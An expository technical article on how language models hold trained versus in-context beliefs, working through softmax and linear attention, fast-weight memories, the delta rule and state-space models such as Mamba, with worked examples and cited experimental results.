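# Fast weights, recurrent state and test-time training: can in-context belief still be told from parametric belief?

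## Weights, context and belief in an ordinary language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. It gets information about the world from training, which sets the numbers inside the network, and from the text a user supplies when the model runs. Researchers call the first kind parametric knowledge and the second contextual, or in-context, knowledge. Beliefs can be divided the same way, and a model can hold one belief from its training and a contrary one from a document. In ordinary models the two kinds are easy to tell apart. Some newer designs turn the incoming text into numbers that work much as trained ones do, and it is unclear which differences between the two kinds of belief remain in those designs. Judging that requires knowing how an ordinary model keeps them separate.

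### How a model stores what it learns

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a parameter as a number that is set during training and then used in the network's computations. Most parameters are weights, the factors by which the network's computing units multiply their inputs. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Activations are the intermediate results that the units compute from a particular input, so they change with the text while the weights stay the same.

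During training, the network predicts the next token of a passage, and a method called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct token more probable. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L (the loss) measures how bad the prediction was and η is a small step size. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the same process on a smaller, chosen body of text, for instance to make the model follow instructions. After that, the developer normally freezes the weights, and people only prompt the model, a stage called inference.

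Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture built around an operation called attention. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set it out compactly. For every token, an attention layer multiplies the token's activations by three trained matrices and so obtains three vectors: a key, a value and a query. The key works as an address, the value as the content filed under that address, and the query as the address to look up. The layer adds the new key and value to those of all earlier tokens and computes

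y = V · softmax(Kᵀq)

Here q is the current query, and K and V contain every key and value so far. The product Kᵀq gives each token a score, which is higher when its key matches the query better. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output y is the average of the values weighted by those shares. For example, if a query scores 4, 1 and 0 against three keys, the shares are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the output is close to the first value.

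The stored keys and values make up the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token, so long texts take more memory and computation. A transformer therefore has a maximum text length, called its context window, and cannot use text outside it. Feed-forward layers between the attention layers process each token separately, using only trained weights.

A frozen model can still learn, in a sense. Given a few examples of a new pattern in its prompt, it will often continue the pattern correctly, which is usually called in-context learning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this happens without any weight update, even for patterns absent from the training data.

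### What it means for a model to believe something

A modest notion of belief is enough to compare the two routes: a steady pattern in what a model states and how it acts, across many differently worded prompts. One answer to one question is weak evidence, since the wording or pressure from the user may have produced it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore asked a model the same neutral question three times in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie, and added two indirect questions for true-or-false claims. When the answers disagreed, they recorded that the model had no belief on the matter.

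An account of a model's beliefs also has to cover its actions, because they do not always match its statements. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after a long conversation. They asked for the models' positions on moral and safety questions and gave them tasks in which choosing one software tool over another implied a position. Under persuasion by another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases but its behavior in only 43.3%. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behavior more often (40.0%) than its stated position (24.9%).

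Is there then one thing behind the statements and the actions that deserves the name? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this directly. They took 500 cases in each of three domains (screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments) and put 16 prompts to each model about every case. Three asked how likely something was and thirteen asked for a decision. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses, and they restricted how z could act: for a yes-or-no decision j,

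logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The restriction matters. With no limit on the link between z and behavior, one number could encode anything at all, whereas here a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. Inferring z from some of the responses, they predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% for chance, and for weak models they did much worse. In the best models a single direct request for a probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power. So "belief" is a useful summary of what a capable model does, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, which is all that Smolin and Wilder tried.

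A belief in this sense can still be shallow. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measures a belief's depth by whether the network applies the claim in distant inferences, whether the belief holds up when challenged, and whether the network represents it internally the same way it does ordinary knowledge.

Whether any of this amounts to real belief is disputed. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that using words like "knows" and "believes" tempts people to see these systems as more human than they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls views on which language models have minds inflationist and views on which they do not deflationist. Chalmers,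 in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute with the term "quasi-belief", which applies to any system whose behavior can be interpreted as a believer's, whether or not it really believes. Comparing trained and contextual belief requires only quasi-belief. A strict deflationist can read "belief" throughout as "stored information that steers output", and the difference between the trained and contextual kinds will still need explaining.

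### The firm in Lyon, or in Ghent

Suppose that in a model's training data, a firm's office is in Lyon. A user then pastes in a document in which the office has moved to Ghent, and asks for the address.

The model learned to associate the firm with Lyon through gradient descent. Each time the training text placed the firm there, the procedure adjusted the weights to make "Lyon" slightly more probable in similar passages. The fact is spread across many weights, which also store much else. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Meng and colleagues on where in the network such facts are processed. In those experiments, the middle feed-forward layers processed the subject of a factual sentence, and the prediction formed mainly in later layers.

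Reading the document's claim about Ghent does not change the weights. As the model processes the document, each attention layer stores a key and a value for every token. The question's queries then match the keys around the word "Ghent", and the corresponding values contribute to the output. The weights still favor "Lyon", so the two claims compete within the same computation. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites evidence that some attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) mainly pass on remembered facts, while others mainly pass on information from the text. This division is loose, as Fouilhé and colleagues cite a later finding that heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly.

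When a prompt contradicts what a language model learned in training, the model usually follows the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tested such conflicts on facts including the location of company headquarters, and across 31 open models, mostly small ones, the trained answer prevailed about 7% of the time. In some of the other cases the model may have had no trained answer to override, since the smallest models had never stored certain kinds of fact, such as who wrote a given book. The balance also depends on the prompt's wording. In Qwen3-14B, rewording alone changed reliance on the trained answer by 95 percentage points. The larger commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested on 450 trivia questions followed the prompt even more often. Shown one contradicting sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had first committed to its trained answer,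 the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

His most informative result for the Lyon case came from changing the instruction. He left the contradicting sentence in the prompt but told five models to use their own knowledge, and they then followed the sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The models had kept the trained answer all along, so the document outweighs Lyon without erasing it.

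Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this weighing into the terms of probability theory. Training supplies prior odds, the context supplies evidence, and the model's resulting odds are the product of the two:

odds after the text = odds from training × strength of the evidence

If training favors Lyon by 50 to 1, and the document is a thousand times more likely to exist if the firm has moved, the resulting odds are 20 to 1 for Ghent. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to models picking up a personality from examples in the prompt, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out behavior. A firm's address probably won't follow the arithmetic so closely, because a change of wording can shift the model's answer. But the formula correctly represents the preference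 for Lyon as the starting odds and the document as evidence for Ghent.

### Six differences

In a frozen transformer the two claims differ in at least six respects.

1. When the information was written. Lyon entered during training, through many small adjustments, before any user saw the model. Ghent entered at inference, in a single pass over the document.

2. Where it is held. Lyon is in the parameters. Ghent is in the key-value cache, which consists of activations.

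3. How long it lasts. Lyon stays until the developer trains the model again. Ghent goes when the conversation ends, or earlier if the document slides out of the context window. The same limit applies to a change of mind. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found lines of conversation that led models to reverse or suspend even very basic commitments, though some newer models resisted longer. With frozen weights, a fresh conversation starts again from the original commitment.

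4. Which copies share it. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and all of them have Lyon. Only the copy processing the document has Ghent. Smolin and Wilder accordingly separate the beliefs of a model, meaning a set of weights, from those of an instance, meaning the weights together with a particular text. They let two models reason about the same case several times over and then asked each resulting instance for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers went with which piece of reasoning the instance had in its context.

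5. Whether the model can go back to the source text. While the document remains in the window, attention can return to any token of it, and so the model can quote the sentence about Ghent or check the date at the top of the page. The articles that put the firm in Lyon are out of reach. The model may be able to recite a passage from one of them, but it has no original to check the recitation against.

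6. How easily someone can remove it. The user deletes the document, runs the model again, and Ghent is gone without residue. Lyon has no such handle. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, names the difficulty of correcting embedded knowledge without costly retraining as one of the field's main problems. Surgical methods exist that alter selected weights so as to swap one fact for another, but the one that Slocum and colleagues tried performed poorly on nearly every measure of depth. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents often did implant a new claim firmly, which is a good deal more work than deleting a file.

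In frozen transformers, these six features always came together. Information written in training was also stored in the parameters, durable, common to all copies, cut off from its source and hard to remove. Information from the prompt was the opposite in all six respects. Even fine-tuning kept the features together, since a developer who fine-tunes the model on the Ghent document changes that information from contextual to parametric in all six respects at once.

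So nobody had to decide which feature made a belief parametric, and definitions in the literature use different ones. Augenstein describes parametric knowledge as acquired in training and embedded in the weights, which combines two features. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the weights from the text in the context window. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to entities tied to a particular conversation, so his distinction depends on how long the information lasts and which copies of the model share it. All of these definitions classify Lyon and Ghent the same way in the example of the firm's address. They may disagree about a model with fast weights, a matrix or small network whose entries the input rewrites while the model runs.

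## Linear attention as a weight matrix written by the context

An attention layer without its softmax has fast weights, because a few lines of algebra turn its list of stored tokens into a matrix of the same form as a trained weight matrix.

### From a list of tokens to a matrix

Without the softmax, the attention formula y = V · softmax(Kᵀq) becomes

y = V(Kᵀq)

Matrix multiplication gives the same result however one groups the factors, so this equals

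y = (VKᵀ)q

The grouping makes no difference to the output, but it changes what the layer must store. In the first version the layer compares the query with each key, and so has to keep every key and value. In the second it can multiply values by keys before any query arrives and keep only the product, W = VKᵀ. Token by token, that product is a sum:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a table in which the number in row i and column j is the i-th entry of the value times the j-th entry of the key. A value (3, 1) and a key (1, 2) give a table with the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). Each new token adds one such table to the running total, and the layer reads the total by multiplying it by the query:

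Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Wₜqₜ

Unlike a key-value cache, W stays the same size however long the text gets. The work per token also stays constant, so the total work grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically, which is why the method is called linear attention.

The reading step, y = Wq, is the same operation that a plain trained layer applies to its input. It does not depend on whether W came from gradient descent months ago or from a document the model read a moment ago. The trained matrices that turn each token into a key, a value and a query stay frozen. These slow weights determine what a given sentence writes to W, so two differently trained models that read the same document end up with different values of W.

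A programmer could also run the same layer with the full list of keys and values and get identical outputs for every text. The claim that the firm's office is in Ghent would then sit in activations, as in an ordinary cache, rather than in a matrix that works as a weight. Working software mixes the two forms. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which cuts the text into chunks, uses the list inside each chunk and passes a matrix from one chunk to the next. In a single run, the layer then retrieves a sentence about Ghent from stored activations within the same chunk and from a weight matrix in later chunks. For this kind of layer, whether a claim is held in weights or activations depends on how someone grouped the multiplication, so that distinction can't separate two kinds of belief.

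Without the softmax, nothing the list contains beyond W affects the output, even though the list preserves every token separately. As Irie and Gershman point out, even an endlessly growing list is then no more powerful than the fixed-size matrix. So an ordinary transformer's ability to go back to one particular sentence depends on the softmax as well as on the cache.

### Feature maps and the missing denominator

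Simply deleting the softmax has a cost. The scores can turn negative, and they no longer add up to one. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues took a milder course and replaced the softmax with something that still allows the regrouping. The softmax gives each token a share proportional to exp(k·q), and no finite calculation splits that exponential into one part for the key and another for the query. They substituted φ(k)·φ(q), where φ, the feature map, acts on each vector separately and returns only positive numbers. Theirs turns each entry x into x + 1 if x is positive and into eˣ otherwise. The output is then

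y = Wφ(q) / (z·φ(q))

where W is the sum of the terms vφ(k)ᵀ and z is the sum of the vectors φ(k). Dividing by z·φ(q) makes the shares add up to one, so the output is again an average of the stored values.

Most later models keep some form of φ and drop the denominator. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, found that z grows with every token and can make the model unstable. They instead divided each key and query by the sum of its entries, and their models then predicted text slightly better without the denominator than with it. Irie and Gershman recommend a more recent method, which rescales keys and queries to length one. The examples below assume keys of length one and leave out φ.

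### Fast weights before transformers

The idea behind W predates the transformer. In the 1980s several researchers proposed connections whose strength could change quickly. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) gave every connection in a network two weights, a slow one that stored long-term knowledge and a fast one that changed more readily and decayed toward zero. The network computed with their sum, and the paper described the fast weights as a temporary overlay on that knowledge.

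They trained a small network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings until it knew them all, and then on 5 unrelated pairs, which damaged its memory of the original ones. When they briefly retrained it on some of the original pairs, the rest recovered almost as well, even if the retrained part was only a tenth of the total. Each pair's information is spread over many connections, so retraining on a few pairs pushes all the weights back toward their earlier values. If the fast weights absorb this retraining, the old knowledge returns until those weights decay, and then the new knowledge comes back. So the network could temporarily hold a belief that its slow weights no longer supported.

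In that design the same gradient descent adjusted both sets of weights, which differed only in speed and decay. No part of the network had learned what to write. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, added a slow network trained to compute weight changes for a fast one. In one test the system had to remember where a driver had parked. One input unit stood for the question "where is my car?" and three output units for the possible parking slots. A detector came on briefly when the driver parked, and the system then had to keep the answer available through a delay of random length while irrelevant signals came in. It learned the task within 6,000 time steps by making a strong temporary connection between the question and the current slot. This is very close to the case of the firm's address, because the weight leads from a question to its current answer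 and changes when the answer does.

For the parking task, the slow network had a separate output for every fast weight, which becomes impractical in larger networks. Schmidhuber's other option gave the slow network one output for each unit at either end of the fast connections, and set each weight change to the product of the two corresponding outputs. The weight changes then form an outer product, with one set of outputs serving as the key and the other as the value. On a simpler task, in which one event turned a switch on and another reset it, the version with separate outputs needed 300 steps and the outer-product version needed 800. In his 1992 journal article, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, Schmidhuber presented the method as an alternative to recurrent networks and argued that a single weight might store what such networks needed a whole unit to store.

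Schlag and colleagues proved that linear attention is formally equivalent to the early fast-weight system, apart from the denominator. The early system also passed its fast weights through a bounded function after each addition. Removing that function and adding a trained query gives the equations of linear attention. Irie and Gershman note that the same algebra had appeared earlier, in a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues and, for a much simpler learning machine, in 1964.

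Irie and Gershman also revisit the comparison with the brain that motivated the early proposals. In their account, the matrix W corresponds to the density of AMPA receptors, which carry most of the fast signaling between neurons. Stimulation can change this density within seconds, and calcium entering through another type of receptor would determine what gets written. Training the slow weights would correspond to evolution, and learning from context would correspond to what a person learns in a lifetime. They call this comparison speculative, and the mathematics does not depend on it.

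### One key, two cities

Suppose a document says on page one that the firm's office is in Lyon, and on page five that it has moved to Ghent. Both claims now come from the context. Let a single unit-length key k stand for "the firm's address", and let the values for Lyon and Ghent be (1, 0) and (0, 1).

After page one, W = (1, 0)kᵀ. A query equal to k returns (1, 0), because kᵀk = 1. On page five the additive rule adds (0, 1)kᵀ, so the same query returns (1, 1), which is both cities at equal strength. If page two had mentioned Lyon again, the result would be (2, 1), and the outdated address would be stronger because it was mentioned more often. Irie and Gershman give repetition as the basic failure of the additive rule, because storing the same pair twice doubles the value under that key, which then no longer matches what the text supplied.

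A sum is also the same in any order, so the matrix has no record that Ghent came later. This is less of a problem in deep models than the example suggests, because after the first layer a token's key and value depend on the text before it. The sentence about the move can therefore produce a different key or a stronger value than a plain mention of Ghent would.

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive rule with the delta rule, a method of error correction that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Before writing, the layer looks up what the matrix currently returns for the key, and then it writes only the difference:

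v̄ = Wk

W ← W + β(v − v̄)kᵀ

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. On page five the lookup returns v̄ = (1, 0). With β = 1, the layer adds (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) under the key, and the query then returns (0, 1), which is Ghent alone. With β = 0.5, it returns (0.5, 0.5). The layer computes β from the current token using trained weights, so training determines how far a new sentence overrides earlier ones.

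With β = 1 this is a revision in the strict sense, because the final matrix, (0, 1)kᵀ, is the same one that a document mentioning only Ghent would have left. An ordinary transformer would still have the keys and values from page one in its cache and could report that the office used to be in Lyon. A delta-rule layer has lost that information unless the model also stored it under another key, such as one for the former address, or in another layer.

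However, the delta rule corrects only what W stores. If the model also learned in training that the office is in Lyon, that belief is in the slow weights, which the rule neither reads nor changes. W starts at zero for each text, so the first mention of Ghent has no earlier entry to replace, even if the model has a firm trained belief in Lyon. The two claims interact only later in the computation, when the layer's output feeds into the rest of the network. In this respect, the conflict between context and training is the same as in an ordinary transformer.

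### Interference and capacity

So far there has been only one key. Real documents contain many facts, and their keys overlap. Take two keys, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length one, and let the values be single numbers, 2 and 5. W then has just one row, and the additive rule gives

W = 2·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4)

The first key now returns 5 instead of 2. The second returns 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2 instead of 5. The overlap of the two keys, their dot product, is 0.6, and each answer is off by 0.6 times the other value: 0.6 × 5 = 3 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. In general, for keys of length one,

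Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ), summed over all i other than j

Recall is therefore exact when the keys are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two different keys is zero. Otherwise, one association can interfere with the recall of another. *SWGDN* (2026), which adds a short window of ordinary attention to a delta-rule model, still calls this interference a basic weakness of fixed-size memories.

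The value 6.2 is larger than any value the text supplied. With the denominator from the previous formula, the two answers would be 3.125 and 3.875, which are between 2 and 5 but still heavily mix the two stored values. Softmax attention can do much better because its shares depend on the length of the query. If training makes the query for the first fact ten times longer, its scores against the two keys are 10 and 6, the softmax shares are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is 2.05. In the linear memory, making the query ten times longer only multiplies the answer by ten, or leaves it unchanged if the denominator is included.

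The delta rule reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. After the first write, W is (2, 0), which returns 1.2 for the second key. The rule adds the missing 3.8, which gives W = (4.28, 3.04). The second key now returns exactly 5, but the first returns 4.28 instead of 2, even though the text never contradicted the first fact. If the document kept repeating both facts, each further round would cut the remaining error to 36% of its previous size, and W would approach (2, 4.75), which returns both values correctly.

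Two overlapping keys can therefore coexist in two dimensions, given enough repetition, but a third key cannot have an unrelated answer. The key (0, 1) equals 1.25 times the second key minus 0.75 times the first. Because reading is linear, its answer must be 1.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 2 = 4.75. The matrix would return that number even if the text had never mentioned the third fact, and storing a different number would change the answer for at least one of the first two keys. Similarly, among any d + 1 keys in d dimensions, at least one is a combination of the others. A matrix that reads keys of d numbers can therefore hold at most d unrelated facts exactly, whatever rule is used to write them.

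This limit applies to exact recall from one matrix. A language model has many matrices, and the right word only has to score higher than the others. When a transformer runs out of context window, it loses the oldest tokens entirely, whereas an overfull matrix still returns a value for every query, but that value mixes several facts.

### The delta rule as a step of gradient descent

The delta rule also has a derivation that brings it closer to ordinary training. Define a loss that measures how far the matrix is from returning the value v for the key k:

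L(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖²

Its gradient with respect to W is (Wk − v)kᵀ. A gradient descent step of size β gives

W − β(Wk − v)kᵀ = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The right-hand side is the delta rule, so each token is one training example, with the key as the input, the value as the correct answer and β as the learning rate. Irie and Gershman show that the additive rule is also a gradient step, but on the loss −vᵀWk. That loss has no minimum because a larger W can always lower it, so repeated sentences keep adding to the matrix. The delta rule's loss reaches zero once the matrix stores the pair, and further repetition then changes nothing.

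In an ordinary transformer, one could say that gradient descent wrote Lyon and that nothing like it wrote Ghent. In a delta-rule layer, a gradient step wrote Ghent too. The two steps still differ in when they took place and what they optimized. Pretraining rewards correct prediction of real text, while the step inside the layer only trains W to return a value that the slow weights produced. That step doesn't check the value against any outside standard, so it treats true and false sentences alike. The slow weights did, however, learn from real text which keys, values and step sizes lead to good predictions later on. Newer designs go further and replace W with a deeper network, which gradient steps update as the model processes text.

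### What the 2021 experiments found

Schlag and colleagues first tested the capacity limit on artificial data. They gave models a sequence of random key-value pairs with no repeated keys, then asked for the value paired with one of the keys. With keys of 64 numbers, plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, very close to the theoretical limit. When feature maps expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 numbers, errors began at about that many pairs. Softmax attention did best, though it had trouble learning the task fully beyond 500 pairs.

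A second test posed the Lyon and Ghent problem on a small scale. Each sequence had 40 pairs but only 20 different keys, so many keys received a new value, and the correct answer was always the latest one. The additive rule failed even though the matrix had more than enough capacity. The delta rule learned the task better than every alternative tested.

They then trained small language models on WikiText-103, a 103-million-word collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, where a score of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Each matrix in the small model had room for 16 orthogonal keys, but the context was 256 words long, so the memory was far over capacity.

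| Test perplexity (lower is better) | Small model, 256-word context | Medium model, 384-word context | Medium model, unlimited context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 | not applicable |
| Linear attention, additive rule | 38.3 | 33.0 | over 260 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 | 29.4 |

The delta rule recovered well over half of the gap to the transformer in the small model and a little under half in the medium one. In the last column, W carried over from one stretch of text to the next without a reset. The additive model broke down completely under this condition, while the delta-rule model did slightly better than with a limited context. Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a cache of earlier text, scored 65.5 when its memory was as small as W. With a memory about 16 times as large, it scored 27.4 and was ahead again.

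The delta rule also helped when the memory was not overfull. Doubling the capacity beyond that point brought no gain, and Schlag and colleagues suggested that predicting text may seldom require exact recall. That is plausible for perplexity, which averages over all words. But answering a question about one address does require exact recall, so a good perplexity score is weak evidence that a model will keep such a fact intact. The models were also very small, with 40 and 90 million parameters, so the figures are best read as a comparison of update rules.

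### What later work built on the delta rule

Either network in the design can be more complex. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) gave the fast network connections that feed its previous output back into it. In the small setting, the best version reached a perplexity of 33.8, slightly better than the transformer's 34.1. But these models are slow to train on modern hardware because they have to process a text one token at a time.

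The simpler delta rule avoided that problem once Yang and colleagues found a way in 2024 to train it on many tokens in parallel. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes the models that followed. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay gate, a factor that shrinks the whole matrix before each write. RWKV-7 uses a generalized form of the rule, and DeltaProduct applies several corrections per token.

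Another change was to let β go up to 2. With β = 2 and a value of zero, the update negates what the matrix returns for a key. A model can use this to track something that flips back and forth, such as whether a light is on after many presses of the switch. Irie and Gershman report that purely additive models, and models that only shrink the old state, fail on tasks of this kind, while delta-rule models can solve them. So a fast weight matrix can maintain a belief about a changing situation and update it from events that don't explicitly state the new condition.

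Fast weights have also been added to existing models. *MemBodied* (2026), which uses a fast-weight matrix to give robots a memory, describes a system by Lei and colleagues that attaches a fixed-size matrix to a language model. The matrix changes as the text comes in, and what the model reads from it adjusts the model's ordinary attention. In such a system, one document can leave its claim about Ghent both as cache entries and as a change to the matrix.

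Irie and Gershman report that recent fast-weight models match transformers on average across many language tasks but are still much worse at retrieving a precise item from the text. They also show that many recent architectures with unrelated names, including Mamba-2, write to their memory with the same outer product and differ mainly in how they shrink what is already stored.

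## State-space models and gated recurrent memories

Mamba-2 writes to its memory with an outer product, as linear attention does, but its design started from the state-space models of control engineering. A state-space model describes a system by a hidden state that changes over time and an output that depends on that state. In a language model, the state is a fixed-size set of numbers that a layer carries from one token to the next. The layer can use earlier text only through those numbers.

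### The recurrence

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write the model as two equations:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here xₜ is one of the current token's activations and hₜ, the state, is a list of N numbers. Aₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and Bₜ sets how it adds the new input. The second equation, the readout, uses Cₜ to turn the state into an output. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, with A = 0.9 and B = 1. The inputs 5, 0 and 0 then produce the states 5, 4.5 and 4.05, and each state replaces the previous one, so the layer keeps no separate copy of the original 5.

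Early models of this kind, such as S4, used the same A, B and C for every token, so a company's address faded at the same rate as a filler word. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, instead computed B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. The step size works through A, a trained negative number: the layer multiplies the old state by e^(ΔA), and it scales the new input by roughly Δ. A large Δ therefore clears the state and takes in the current token, while a Δ near zero keeps the state and ignores the token. In the simplest case the recurrence becomes

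hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that trained weights compute from the token. Recurrent networks had used gates of this form since the 1990s.

Gu and Dao tested input-dependent parameters on a copying task in which the tokens to remember were scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A network with S4 layers got 18.3% right, and the same network with input-dependent parameters got 97.0%. In another test, the model saw a pair of tokens and had to supply the second when the first appeared again. Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 tokens and still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million. So a recurrent state can hold a fact over very long sequences if the gates stay nearly shut to everything else. However, that test required the model to remember very little, and a real document contains many facts that the model might need to answer a later question.

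### How fast a memory fades

Mamba-2 reduces Aₜ to a single number αₜ between 0 and 1 in each head, which makes it a plain decay gate. If the gate stays constant, a fraction αⁿ of the old content remains after n tokens, and half of it is gone after

n = ln 0.5 / ln α

With α = 0.99, the half-life is about 69 tokens, or a few sentences. It rises to 693 tokens at 0.999 and about 6,900 at 0.9999. After 1,000 tokens at 0.99, roughly 0.004% of the original content remains. Old content loses influence because later writes enter at full strength. Decay alone shrinks everything in the state by the same factor, so it leaves the proportions unchanged.

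This helps when a document puts the firm's office in Lyon on page one and in Ghent on page five. Under the additive rule, the query returned both cities at equal strength. If 69 tokens separate the two sentences and the gate is 0.99, the query returns (0.5, 1), which makes Ghent twice as strong as Lyon. An extra mention of Lyon another 69 tokens earlier raises the result only to (0.75, 1). But the gate also halves the strength of every other fact from that stretch of text, including facts that nothing later contradicted. The delta rule instead corrects the value stored under one key.

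The same step size controls both forgetting and writing. In a head with A = −1, a step of 0.01 keeps 99% of the state and writes the new token at strength 0.01, while a step of 2 keeps 14% and writes at strength 2. A head can write new text strongly only by losing older content, unless its A is close to zero. With A = −0.01, a step of 2 still keeps 98%. Since A differs between heads, one layer can combine short memories with long ones. Because the gates depend on the text, some inputs can make the state lose earlier context.

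Like other models that only shrink their old state, Mamba-2 cannot track something that flips back and forth. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, found that it did no better than chance when tested on whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. Their model, which also lets pairs of numbers in the state rotate, solved the task.

### The same computation as masked attention

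Writing out the recurrence for three tokens, with the step size folded into B, gives

y₃ = (C₃·B₃)x₃ + α₃(C₃·B₂)x₂ + α₃α₂(C₃·B₁)x₁

If one calls C the query, B the key and x the value, this is linear attention in which every gate since a token has shrunk that token's score. Dao and Gu call the result a duality, because the same layer has a recurrent form and an attention form:

Y = (L ∘ QKᵀ)V

Each row of Q, K and V corresponds to one token, in order, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask L contains products of gates. For three tokens, if the second token's gate is 0.9 and the third's is 0.5, the rows of L are (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 1, 0) and (0.45, 0.5, 1). The zeros prevent later tokens from affecting earlier outputs. If every gate is 1, the formula reduces to plain linear attention.

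Dao and Gu mixed the two forms, as software for linear attention does. This made the core computation two to eight times faster than the original Mamba's and allowed states at least eight times as large. In models that forget, too, the sentence about Ghent can therefore be described either as a fading entry in a list or as part of a state.

Softmax attention can give an early token nearly all the weight if its key matches the query well enough, but the masked form also multiplies the match by every gate applied since that token. If the product of those gates, which is the mask entry, is 0.00004, even a perfect match has almost no influence if the model has since written anything similar.

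### What a fixed-size state can carry

A model with a fixed-size state can't avoid the problem by never forgetting. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit on how reliably such a model can copy text, whatever its update rule. Suppose the model reads L random tokens from a vocabulary of D and must then repeat them. Its answer depends only on its state after reading. If the state can take S different values, the model can give at most S different answers, but there are Dᴸ possible texts. It therefore copies correctly with a probability of at most S/Dᴸ. This limit holds for any number of trained parameters, so extra slow weights don't raise it unless the state grows too.

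The limit is high, though. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the state of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters as 25 million numbers, under 2% of the model's size. Even at 16 bits each, those numbers could store about 25 million tokens, far more than most documents contain.

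Real models fail much earlier, because they have to learn to pack text into the state and get it out again. Their readout is linear, so the limit on linear memories applies, and a Mamba-2 head with keys of 128 numbers can return at most 128 unrelated values exactly. In Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 characters. When models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens had to copy longer ones, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' declined gradually. In another of their tests, models had to find one person's number in a phone book included in the prompt. Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, although the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text.

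A larger state does help. Shen and colleagues enlarged the state of a gated linear-attention model by half, adding almost no parameters, and trained it further. The model then scored an average of 42.2% at finding details planted in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, compared with 26.0% for a version that had the same additional training but kept the original state size.

### Why position matters

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon Mamba 7B and Mamba 1.4B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked about one of them. Accuracy was high for the first and last statements and dipped in the middle. Decay alone would suggest that a recurrent model remembers only the latest statements well.

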